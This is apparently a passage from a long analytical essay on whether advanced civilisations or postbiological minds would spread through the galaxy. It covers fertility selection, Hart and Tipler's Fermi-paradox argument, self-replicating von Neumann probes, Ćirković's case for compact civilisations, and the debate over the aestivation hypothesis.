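The first population falls for four generations and then grows rapidly. The second shrinks towards zero, even though the minority's women have twice as many daughters as replacement requires. At that fertility, the threshold is a leaving rate of 50%. In general, a high-fertility group grows on its own only if the number of daughters per woman multiplied by the share who stay is above one. A group with 1.2 daughters per woman shrinks if more than a sixth of those daughters leave.

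In the shrinking population, women from larger families tend to have larger families themselves. Daughters of minority women have 1.28 daughters on average, counting those who left the minority, against 0.8 for daughters of majority women. People cite this kind of correlation as evidence of a coming recovery, but here it appears in a population that is dying out.

The example assumes that women in the minority keep having two daughters each for ten generations, but Arenberg and colleagues give evidence that real high-fertility groups don't stay so fertile. They used survey data from 48 countries, mostly poor or middle-income, and in 46 of them women born later had fewer children by age 30. The same was true of each of 16 groups in India, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in towns. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but family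 size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

The argument shows only that renewed growth isn't inevitable. Some groups pass the test today. The Amish of North America have large families and keep most of their children, and their numbers have been doubling about every twenty years. Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa model in more detail how parents pass on their way of life. In their model, such groups become a larger share of the population until the whole population grows again, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026). Selection might also make members less likely to leave. If the tendency to stay is partly inherited, those who leave in each generation take some of the tendency to leave with them,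 much as strong fliers may have left weak ones behind on islands.

Over the next century, Arenberg and colleagues seem to have the better case, since birth rates are falling even in the groups that would have to drive a recovery. Over thousands of years their case looks weaker, because a single group whose birth rate stayed above replacement would be enough for a recovery. The disagreement is over whether any group can do that while the society around it keeps changing, and the data so far can't settle it. After two generations, or about sixty years, the two populations in the table differ by only 3% in size.

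We also couldn't infer from a return to population growth how much each person would use. The Amish multiply faster than their neighbours but do without cars and mains electricity. Selection for large families could in principle fill a country with people who each consume relatively little.

### One species over two centuries

The human case supports only limited conclusions. Humans are a single species, and their numbers began to grow fast only around 1800, and much later in some regions. Most of the growth in their energy use came from burning coal, oil and gas, which still supply 86% of primary energy, according to Carbon Brief. These fuels took hundreds of millions of years to build up, and how people used them may be weak evidence of how planners behave without such a windfall.

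Human minds are also still products of evolution. People use energy to keep warm, eat well, travel and impress each other, and natural selection probably gave them much of their desire for these things. A mind with a different origin might want none of them. The fall in birth rates may be just as peculiar to humans, because it depended on a difference between what our ancestors wanted, such as sex, and the children that used to result. Contraception would not slow the spread of a mind whose final goal was to copy itself.

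## Self-replicating probes: the galaxy filled by machines

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astronomer Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed in our galaxy, some of them would already be here. He started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He supposed that a civilisation with interstellar ships would settle the nearest stars, and that those settlements would send out ships of their own. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, without pausing to build new ships, would spread across the galaxy in 650,000 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives Hart's upper limit as 2 million years, which is a five-thousandth of the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

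Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, list the four kinds of explanation Hart considered for why we see no aliens on Earth: interstellar travel might be impossible, aliens might not want to come, they might not have had time, or they might have come without our noticing. His objection to the second is the most relevant to what advanced minds would do. He wrote that a lack of interest in space might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might feel differently, as might the inhabitants of every other planet. The explanation works only if it holds for every civilisation at every stage of its history. Hart thought that implausible and concluded that we are alone in the galaxy.

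Hart's colonists were living creatures, which would need food, air and shelter on a voyage of decades or more. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), the physicist Frank Tipler proposed sending machines instead. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, saw this as a way to avoid the cost and fragility of humanoid settlers. Tipler's machine is a von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how a machine could copy itself. The probe flies to a star and builds copies from the raw materials it finds there. The copies leave for other stars and do the same. The makers need to pay only for the first probe, as Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) points out.

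In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), a later restatement of his argument, Tipler claims that almost any motive would lead a species with the technology to launch a self-replicating probe. A species that only wanted someone to talk to, for example, could send one to search for other intelligent life. Tipler also assumes, on Darwinian grounds, that survival will be a central motive of every intelligent species, which is more plausible for species that evolved than for minds that did not. But the argument requires only that one species had a reason to launch a probe, even if the probes themselves want nothing.

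The crossing time depends on the probe's speed v, the distance d between stops, and the time T that it spends building copies at each. If the galaxy is L light-years across, the probes need L/d stages, each lasting d/v + T years, so the crossing takes

(L/d) × (d/v + T) = L/v + LT/d.

*Eternity in six hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) notes that a probe the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. If such probes crossed a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping every 10 light-years to copy themselves, they would spend 1 million years in flight and 5 million at stops. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the total would be 15 million years. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* gives Tipler's figure as about 300 million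 years, which is 3% of the galaxy's age. That would require an average speed of 100 kilometres a second, compared with very roughly 30 for existing interplanetary probes.

### Settling at the pace of population growth

Hart's crossing times assume that each colony sends out ships soon after its founding. In 1981 William Newman and the astronomer Carl Sagan published a model in which colonies might take far longer. Drake (1985) compares the spread in their model to the diffusion of a gas. Settlers move on as their world fills up, so a population that grows slowly also spreads slowly. Biologists also use models of this kind for invading animals. In these models, the frontier's speed typically rises with the square root of the population's growth rate, so a population that grows a hundredth as fast spreads a tenth as fast.

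According to the results Wright and colleagues summarise, the galaxy fills in about 100 million years if civilisations last a long time and keep growing. With zero population growth, filling it can take 10 billion years, about as long as the galaxy has existed. Zero growth is a plausible assumption, since human birth rates are now close to replacement. If the populations of advanced species generally stop growing, most of the galaxy could still be empty without anyone having decided to leave it that way.

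Wright and colleagues doubt that crowding has much to do with settlement. Ships could hardly relieve it, since they would have to carry away tens of millions of people a year just to stop the Earth's present population from growing. Wright and colleagues also point out that small groups founded Europe's overseas colonies for social and political reasons once ships could make the crossing, not because Europe had run out of room. A planet with a stable population could send out ships for similar reasons.

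Their other objection is that Newman and Sagan treated the stars as fixed points. Stars move relative to one another, so new ones keep coming near each colony. Wright and colleagues assume ships that travel at 30 kilometres a second, reach no farther than 10 parsecs (about 33 light-years) and leave each colony once every 10,000 years, with no improvement in technology. By their estimate, colonies would still fill the galaxy within 100 million to a billion years. The ships would have to keep working for tens of thousands of years, which no machine has done, but the estimate shows that zero population growth would not necessarily keep the galaxy empty.

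Population pressure would not hold back von Neumann probes, because they copy themselves at every stop, so Sagan and Newman needed a different answer to Tipler.

### Would a prudent civilisation build them?

Tipler took the absence of self-replicating probes as evidence that there is nobody to build them. Sagan and Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). They argued that von Neumann probes, given the time available, would have begun to consume a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials, as Centauri Dreams reports. Any civilisation able to build such probes, they said, would realise that doing so was suicidal. *[LINK] Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI* describes the fear behind this, that a copying error might produce probes that ignore the limits on their reproduction or wipe out their makers' home world.

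The danger could grow quickly. Freitas's replicator weighed 500 tonnes. If it and all its descendants each made one copy every 500 years and never ran short of material, they would outweigh Mercury after 60 doublings, or 30,000 years.

Probes could start copying themselves without limit even if nobody intended it. If one probe in a million had a fault that caused this, and its copies inherited the fault, the faulty probes would eventually outnumber the rest. Once the makers had launched the first probes, selection would determine which kinds spread. This is a good reason for a careful civilisation not to launch, but it doesn't fully answer Tipler, because a careless civilisation could launch anyway. The more destructive the probes, the harder it is to explain why none from a careless civilisation have reached us.

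Newman and Sagan also held that civilisations eventually outgrow their colonising phase. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis claimed in 1984 that only civilisations that outgrow expansion survive. If so, the galaxy could contain many old civilisations that have no wish to expand.

Wright and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the "monocultural fallacy", because it takes an explanation that might fit one culture and applies it to all of them. The explanation becomes less plausible as the number of civilisations grows. Suppose each has a 99% chance of never launching a replicator, independently of the others. With five civilisations, there is a 95% chance that all refrain. With a thousand, the chance is about one in 23,000. For even odds that all thousand refrain, each would need a 99.93% chance of refraining. Assuming that there have only ever been a few civilisations would avoid this problem,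 but it would largely concede Hart's point.

The calculation relies heavily on the assumption that civilisations succeed or fail independently. If expansion destroys civilisations for a reason that applies everywhere, a thousand could fail as easily as one. Papagiannis's claim needs such a cause, and it also needs the collapse to come early, because a civilisation that founds colonies before it perishes leaves them behind. Its line keeps growing if each colony founds, on average, more than one successful colony before collapsing, much the same condition that a high-fertility minority has to meet. Colonies that last 30,000 years and launch a ship every 10,000 years would launch three each, so they could lose nearly two-thirds of their ships and still spread. Short-lived civilisations that expand could therefore come to outnumber much longer-lived ones that never leave home.

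Enforcement could also produce universal restraint. A singleton that spread first could place probes throughout the galaxy to prevent anyone else from building replicators. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this one of the few explanations for why we see no alien civilisations that their work does not weaken, since it requires only one decision-maker. But such a civilisation would have to occupy the galaxy to enforce restraint on others, so it would not have outgrown expansion itself.

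Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, writes that the debate between Sagan and Tipler had no clear winner. Hart and Tipler seem to have had the stronger argument that not every civilisation would refrain from spreading. Their conclusion that we are alone is less secure, because it also assumes that a machine can keep copying itself for millions of years without breaking down, and that we would notice if one were here.

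### One launch in place of a long lineage

Tipler's probes spread from star to star, so with stops 10 light-years apart, reaching the far side of the galaxy takes ten thousand rounds of copying. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that most of these rounds are unnecessary. A coasting probe uses no fuel, so a distant galaxy is as easy to reach as a near one, apart from the greater risk of a collision. Probes from one planetary system could therefore fly directly to every galaxy within reach.

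Armstrong and Sandberg work through the plan for our solar system. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet and send the material into orbit as more solar collectors. These supply power for more mining, and after 31 years the robots have taken Mercury apart. The collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into usable power, which drives launchers such as coilguns (which accelerate objects with magnetic fields). Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and, in most versions, a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Dust could destroy some probes on the way, so Armstrong and Sandberg plan for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest.

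| Braking rocket | Probe mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes | Energy (joules) | Launch time at full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |
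| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 9.05 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes |

The version without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probes, which works only for very distant galaxies.

A single fission probe leaves with about 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules, equal to four-fifths of the world's energy supply in 2025. A civilisation that can use the output of a whole star could supply the energy for the entire programme in six hours at most. Each replicator that arrives builds its own ring of collectors and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations of copying can reach nearly every star.

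The 30-gram replicator is a bold assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighing about a gram is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making acorns, but an acorn grows in soil, while the replicator would have to work on an asteroid. With Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, the launch would take between 754 and 11,400 years at full power, still very short on a cosmic scale. They think the weakest points of the design are rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard for probes to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

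With so few generations, selection has little opportunity to act. Suppose each round of copying has a one in a thousand chance of changing a probe's goals. After three rounds, 99.7% of lineages still have the original goals, but after ten thousand rounds only about one in 22,000 does. Armstrong and Sandberg draw the same contrast with Robin Hanson's colonisation race, in which many short hops favour the colonists that spread fastest. Their own plan depends on one decision instead of a long lineage, and every probe can carry out the same instructions. A mind with no evolved urge to spread could fill the reachable universe this way if it had some reason to.

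A civilisation may spread for several reasons. Some groups within it may want to settle new places, and others may want to escape their rulers, who might send probes ahead to stop them. It may also spread to survive a war or a nearby supernova, or to prevent anyone else from using the universe against it. This last motive could lead even a civilisation with no use for the space to send out "police probes", which would occupy most of the universe but use very little of its resources.

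Armstrong and Sandberg write that a civilisation always minimises its risk by getting there first. That seems too strong, because it leaves out the risk Sagan and Newman described, that a civilisation's own probes will become the rivals it feared. Having fewer generations of probes makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

If the plan is feasible, universal restraint becomes even harder to believe, because civilisations in other galaxies would have to hold back too. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), a preprint by the astronomer David Kipping, extends the calculation to the whole universe. In one case that Centauri Dreams describes, probes spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if just one galaxy in 240,000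 had started a wave of them.

### A cheaper and quieter programme

Ivliev (2026) makes a much more modest proposal in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, an unrefereed preprint from June 2026 whose figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. He argues that once AI systems can run, repair and extend a civilisation's industry away from its home planet, probes are so cheap and useful that at least some civilisations would send them.

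His example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about a ten-millionth of that of one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes. A square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would supply that in about nine hours. The probe would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light-years and about 10 million years to cross the galaxy. One launch a year for 10,000 years would provide a probe for each of the roughly 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

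These probes would carry archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material, so that something would survive a disaster at home. Ivliev is replying to the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who argued in May 2026 that AI advisers would talk civilisations out of expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks a rational adviser would still want backups. He expects the probes to be small, stay dormant most of the time and use little local material, which would also make them very hard to detect.

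He writes the condition for launching probes as pV > c. Here p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation with no backup elsewhere, V is the value the civilisation puts on its survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, almost any risk of catastrophe seems to justify launching them.

This leaves out the chance s that the probes would work as a backup and save what the civilisation values, which makes the benefit psV. It also leaves out any chance q that the probes may destroy what the civilisation values over the same period. With both included, the condition becomes psV > c + qV, which reduces to ps > q when c is close to zero. Even then, a careful civilisation should launch the probes only if they are likely to prevent more disasters than they cause, which brings back Sagan and Newman's objection.

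Ivliev expects a civilisation to limit how often its probes copy themselves, inspect them and keep the power to shut them down. But an order to shut down would take a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away, and every new copy would have to inherit the limit on copying intact. Probes that couldn't copy themselves would avoid most of this danger, and one launch a year would be enough to cover the nearest 10,000 systems. But sending one to every star in the Milky Way at that rate would take 250 billion years. A civilisation that wanted to reach them all would have to launch probes on a scale closer to Armstrong and Sandberg's, or accept the risk of letting its probes copy themselves.

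## Compact and waiting civilisations: the case that optimisers would not spread

A civilisation that could easily send probes might still prefer not to. Ćirković makes the fullest argument for this in *Against the Empire*, where he points out an inconsistency among people who write about the far future. They explain human behaviour by natural selection and expect our descendants to become postbiological, yet they assume those descendants will keep the aims selection gave us and merely pursue them with better tools.

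If people spread over the Earth because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, then minds with no genes to pass on, no young to protect and no rivals for food lack that reason to spread. Populations can also change without selection, for example when chance makes one variant common or when parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. Ćirković suggests that behaviour could be very different if processes like these dominated.

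He compares two models, which he admits are oversimplified. An empire-state spreads from star to star, uses the resources of a huge volume of space and keeps adding to its population. A city-state lives on the resources of its own planetary system, and perhaps a few nearby ones, and tries to get more out of them, above all more computation. It would still watch the rest of the galaxy closely through telescopes and tiny probes, as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad. Both might therefore have a presence at distant stars, but only the empire-state would multiply there and use the resources.

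### Reasons to stay small

Ćirković thinks an advanced civilisation would have no economic need for an empire. Nanotechnology would let it build things molecule by molecule and so use materials far more efficiently. It also wouldn't have to leave when its star burned out. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and he says the dead star's gravitational field holds at least ten times as much energy. Energy equal to a tenth of the Sun's mass would match the Sun's present output for about 1.5 trillion years, more than a hundred times as long as the Sun will shine. He quotes the astronomer Martin Beech, who concluded that civilisations able to re-engineer their stars would explore "by choice rather than by necessitated practicality".

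This is a good answer to the claim that every old civilisation must eventually migrate. But people often acquire things they don't need, and humanity's total energy use has kept growing even as the world economy has produced more per joule.

His second argument is that interstellar expansion will probably always take a lot of resources. He thinks that colonial empires on Earth, most clearly those of Spain and Portugal, probably cost more than they brought in. Expansion would take far more resources if somebody already lived at the destination and fought back. However, with probes as small as Ivliev's, reaching an empty system might take very few. That would give a civilisation a reason to claim empty systems early, before others occupy them.

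Ćirković also brings up Robin Hanson's scenario of "burning the cosmic commons", in which competing colonists exhaust whatever they reach. He expects advanced civilisations to commit themselves early to a different path, since even we can see how wasteful this would be. That may be too optimistic. Colonists can foresee the waste and still keep competing, because any who stop alone will lose. To stop together, they would need an agreement they could enforce.

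The ethical argument against spreading is that colonists would destroy alien biospheres. NASA acted on a small version of this concern when it changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid any chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. Taking resources that belong to another intelligent species would also be aggression. These are strong reasons to leave living worlds alone, but they don't apply to lifeless asteroids or dead stars, and most of the matter in the galaxy may well be lifeless.

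Ćirković worries that a civilisation with large military and colonial forces could find those forces turned against its own citizens. He considers lasting totalitarian rule one of the few things that could still threaten an advanced civilisation, and he thinks an empire-state would be easier to subvert than a city-state. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Biting Evolution Bullets* that this is exactly backward. Some colonists will want to go farther and faster than others, and controlling them all would take a strong central government that lasted an extremely long time and could suppress unwanted variation. It would also have to act early, because once enough different colonists were moving away fast enough, its threats and rewards would no longer reach them.

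Hanson seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. A programme of small unarmed probes would be of little use to a would-be tyrant, whereas a ban on launching them would have to last as long as anyone could launch one. He adds that stopping the expansion might be worth the risk of totalitarian rule, though he is far from sure.

Ćirković's last argument is from history, which he admits is the weakest kind. City-states have been countless, from ancient Greece and medieval Italy to the Maya, while he counts no more than two dozen empires. But counting states favours small ones, since one empire can absorb a hundred cities, as Rome did. Greek city-states also founded many colonies. Corinth founded Syracuse, settlers from Phocaea founded Marseille, and Greek cities eventually lined much of the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Each colony usually governed itself, so the Greeks spread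 widely without building an empire, and postbiological city-states could do the same.

### How much delay matters

Ćirković also gives a physical reason for expecting civilisations to stay compact. He argues that a civilisation that cares mainly about computing becomes less efficient beyond a certain size because of latency (the delay before a signal arrives), limited bandwidth and noise.

Light takes 8.3 minutes to cover one astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so it crosses a planetary system 100 astronomical units wide in about 14 hours. It takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star. Computers on opposite sides of the system could exchange a question and an answer about 315 times a year, but a single exchange between neighbouring stars would take more than eight years. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure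 of SETI*, suggest that once a civilisation is complex enough, it becomes very hard to place a thinking part so far from the rest that such delays matter.

So it would make little sense to run one train of thought across several stars. But a civilisation could divide its work. Suppose it already has equally good computers at ten stars, including its own, and the farthest is 10 light-years away. A job that would take the home computer T years can go out in ten equal parts, and the last result comes back after

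T/10 + 20 years.

A job of 1,000 years then takes 120 years, while a job of 10 years takes 21 and is better done at home. The break-even point is a job of about 22 years. Delay is a reason to keep short or tightly connected jobs at home, but the other nine stars are still worth using for long jobs that divide easily.

A city-state would also have to divide its work within its own system. Signals across the system are slow by a computer's standards, since a present-day processor runs more than 100 trillion cycles in 14 hours. A mind whose parts all had to communicate quickly would need to be far smaller than a planet, and if only such minds were worth having, most of the home system would go unused too. A civilisation that has learned to share work between Mercury and Neptune has no clear reason to stop at the edge of the system.

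How much communication delay matters also depends on what the civilisation values. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that if knowledge has value only when the whole civilisation shares it, then parts that can no longer communicate add little. If the civilisation values the happiness of individual minds, those minds can be anywhere. Some uses of distant resources need hardly any communication. A backup archive works as well 10 light-years away as it does nearby, and raw material can be sent home without exchanging messages along the way.

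Delay makes a colony harder to control, because nobody at home can correct a mistake there until years after it happens. A cautious civilisation might therefore refuse to send anything that could become a rival. Sagan and Newman had the same worry about self-replicating probes, and it has little to do with efficient computing.

### From no urge to spread to a reason to stay

The first of two steps in Ćirković's main argument is that minds which no longer depend on biology may lose the urge to spread. This seems right, but losing that urge would remove only one reason to expand, and it wouldn't supply a reason to stay. Selection also gave animals a fear of unfamiliar places, an attachment to home and short lives. These all keep animals from travelling, and a postbiological mind might lose them too.

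The astrophysicists Mario Livio and Martin Rees write in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that posthuman evolution won't involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". Machines might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. This is possible, but it would explain why we see nobody only if nearly all of them lived that way. Livio and Rees also think we won't be able to fathom such beings' motives. If so, we have no more reason to expect them to live quietly than to expand.

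Ćirković's second step is to say what advanced minds would want instead, and he borrows his answer from the historian of science Steven Dick. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) argues that a technological civilisation that lasts more than a thousand years will almost certainly become postbiological. He proposes that the main force in cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and he calls this the Intelligence Principle. Ćirković concludes that an advanced civilisation will care most about computing as efficiently as possible.

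A civilisation could follow Dick's principle without staying at home. Dick says that artificial intelligences could roam the galaxy as self-reproducing machines. His defence of the principle is also hard to reconcile with the first step of Ćirković's argument. Dick writes that a society that passed up the chance to become more intelligent would do so "at its own peril", because knowledge gives an advantage over competitors. If societies that fall behind in knowledge still lose out to competitors, those that fall behind in energy and materials probably do too.

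Ćirković and Bradbury's version of the argument assumes that advanced civilisations will tend to process information as efficiently as they can. They list this assumption eighth and call it the most controversial. They defend it by arguing that a civilisation able to foresee the ultimate limits physics sets will devote itself either to pleasure or to the greatest achievements open to it. In both cases, they say, it will want as much computing capacity and efficiency as possible.

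However, capacity depends on the number of joules available as well as on efficiency, which is the amount of computation per joule. A civilisation that wants capacity therefore has a reason to take a second star even after improving its efficiency. If it doubled its efficiency, it would have twice the computation, and if it then took a second star like its own, it would have four times as much.

Ćirković and Bradbury predict that civilisations would migrate to the cold outskirts of the galaxy, because a computer can do more with each joule when its surroundings are colder. Far from the galaxy's light, the maximum computation per joule rises with the square root of the distance from the centre, until the background radiation left over from the Big Bang sets a limit. But the gain may be small. On their figures for starlight near the Sun, a perfectly black object far from any star would settle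 at about 3.5 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), compared with 2.7 kelvin in intergalactic space, so the move would yield less than 30% more computation per joule.

The futurist John Smart expects civilisations to turn inward much more completely. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms until they end up in something like a black hole. He compares this to an embryo's predictable development and regards civilisations that remain in ordinary space as rare developmental failures. In Centauri Dreams' *The goodness of the universe* (2021), he adds that these black-hole-like places might connect a civilisation with all the others that have done the same, an idea he credits to speculation by a few astrophysicists.

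Embryos develop reliably because selection removed lineages whose embryos did not. Smart would need to show that civilisations have a similar history, or that some other cause acts on all of them. Even if dense matter makes the best computer, a civilisation could still want more matter to compress into more computers.

Hanson makes his most direct objection to the second step on Overcoming Bias, where he writes that he knows of "no selection calculation suggesting a central computing imperative". Such a calculation would compare civilisations that send away different amounts, to find which kind ends up with most of the resources. Ćirković only notes that mechanisms other than natural selection might dominate. Hanson answers that there can be genes without DNA, and selection without violence or great expense. Any instructions that copies inherit with small differences could act as genes.

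A reader of Hanson's post also pointed out that latency and noise seem to limit how fast a civilisation should expand, not how large it should eventually become. It is hard to see why a civilisation would always do better with a given amount of computing material than with twice as much. Ćirković has shown that we shouldn't take expansion for granted just because living things do it, but he hasn't shown that most advanced minds would choose to stay at home. A satiable goal could give them a reason to stay, if one star's resources were enough to fulfil it.

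### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation could also be quiet because it is saving its resources for later. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

The idea rests on a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. A bit of memory in an unknown state could be 0 or 1. Erasing it leaves it at 0 whatever it was before, so the memory becomes more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder, or entropy, to fall, so the entropy must go somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T, the energy needed is at least

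E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the temperature halves the cost.

A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means keeping its intermediate results and then undoing the steps that produced them. But it still has to erase bits to clear new memory and correct errors. A civilisation with a fixed store of energy can therefore erase only a limited number of bits at a given temperature.

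The universe cools as it expands. The background radiation is now at about 2.7 kelvin and will keep cooling to a floor of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by a fainter radiation that the accelerating expansion produces. The table gives Landauer's minimum at today's temperature, at that floor, and at an intermediate temperature. Sandberg and colleagues think a civilisation might reasonably start work at the intermediate temperature, because quantum effects would by then cause more errors than heat would.

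| When | Temperature (kelvin) | Minimum energy per erased bit (joules) | Bits erased per joule | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.7 | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 1 |
| In 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ | 9.6 × 10⁻³² | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 270 million |
| In 1.4 trillion years | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ | 3.9 × 10⁵² | 10³⁰ |

If waiting lets a civilisation do 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy, a civilisation that waited and could then turn all of the Earth's mass into energy could do about a hundred times as much computation as it could by using the whole observable universe as fuel today.

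Waiting is worthwhile only if the stored resources are very safe. If a civilisation has a constant yearly chance of losing everything, waiting 1.4 trillion years for a 10³⁰-fold gain is worthwhile on average only when that chance is below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation would have removed most dangers, and that it could pause its minds so that the wait seemed to take no time. They also assume that it can coordinate well enough to stop impatient members from starting early, which makes it close to a singleton.

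The civilisation they describe first expands to gain access to raw materials, then waits. They assume that more resources help with nearly all goals. This premise is striking because Ćirković co-wrote the paper nine years after *Against the Empire*.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept Landauer's formula but argue that it gives a civilisation no reason to wait. Charles Bennett is one of the founders of the theory of reversible computing.

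Their objection starts from the fact that erasing a bit moves entropy elsewhere, so a civilisation needs something that can still absorb it. They call this spare capacity negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. Erasing one bit of error uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky.

The energy needed to dispose of entropy depends on the sky's temperature only if the entropy has to go into the sky. According to Bennett and colleagues, the aestivation argument tacitly relies on this condition, because it treats the civilisation's store as able to supply a great deal of energy but absorb almost no entropy. Real matter isn't like that, and the present universe is full of objects at different temperatures that can absorb a great deal more entropy.

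Take two well-insulated blocks of equal heat capacity C, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. An ideal engine running between them can power a machine that moves entropy out of a computer's memory and into the colder block. No energy leaves the blocks, so they both end at 250 kelvin. Their entropy has risen by

C ln(250/400) + C ln(250/100) ≈ 0.45C,

and dividing this by k ln 2 gives the number of bits erased. If C is one joule per kelvin, that is about 4.7 × 10²² bits. The temperature of the background radiation appears nowhere in the calculation, so the blocks would erase the same number of bits in a trillion years as they do today.

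Eventually a civilisation would use up all such differences, and everything it controlled would be at one temperature. Only the difference between its matter and the colder sky would be left to exploit, and here Bennett and colleagues agree that patience pays. If the matter is at temperature R and the sky at temperature T, the number of bits it can erase before the two are equal is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (R/T − 1 − ln(R/T)).

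Suppose a civilisation's matter starts at 10 kelvin while the sky cools from 10 kelvin to 1. If the civilisation waits until the end to use the temperature difference between them, it can erase 6.7 units of information, where one unit is C/(k ln 2) bits, C is the matter's heat capacity and k is Boltzmann's constant. If it uses the difference twice, each time after the sky's temperature has fallen by the same proportion, it can erase 2.0 units in total. Using it ten times in this way gives 0.29 units, and using every tiny difference as soon as it appears gives almost nothing.

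Even then, instead of waiting, the civilisation can build an insulated container and trap some of the background radiation inside. The trapped radiation is a new reservoir at a different temperature from the rest of the civilisation's matter, so an engine can run between the two as it did between the blocks. The entropy stays where the civilisation can still control it, and nothing it does now reduces what it can do later. It can repeat this as long as it can get more matter to build containers.

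A civilisation would therefore have no reason to wait while any matter it could reach was still uncontrolled or unused. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky gives it another reason to take control of as much of the universe as it can, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

They also consider a source of entropy that the aestivation argument leaves out. Running a computation at a finite speed causes something like friction, and each step produces less entropy the longer it takes. This is a reason to compute slowly, but a civilisation can do that without first waiting a trillion years.

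They acknowledge that their model is simple too. It treats the background radiation as an infinite heat bath with a falling temperature and ignores much of what happens to real radiation in an expanding universe. They say a more realistic treatment might undermine both the original argument and their reply. Still, the claimed gain of 10³⁰ requires that entropy can be transferred only to the background radiation, and today it can be transferred to many other things.

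### Guarding what nobody is using

Even if the rebuttal is wrong and waiting is worthwhile, a civilisation has to keep its resources safe while it waits. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave autonomous machines throughout its territory. These would stop its own members from using the resources early, keep out invaders and prevent younger civilisations from reducing the value of the store, for example by launching self-replicating probes. With enough backup copies, the machines could last an extremely long time while using very few resources.

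A sleeping civilisation could occupy a galaxy without using its resources. If it had machines at every star, an observer might see nothing unusual, but anyone who tried to settle there would soon find out that the galaxy was taken. Ćirković and Bradbury doubted that policing a galaxy could ever be worth the energy and time, but a larger reward for waiting justifies devoting more energy and time to guarding it.

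A civilisation could also wait at home without expanding first. Sandberg and colleagues think such civilisations might be common, since even modest local resources would eventually let them do a great deal. But they call this strategy risky because more expansive civilisations may exist. If a civilisation slept beside a single star for a trillion years, others could take everything else in the meantime, and perhaps its own star too.

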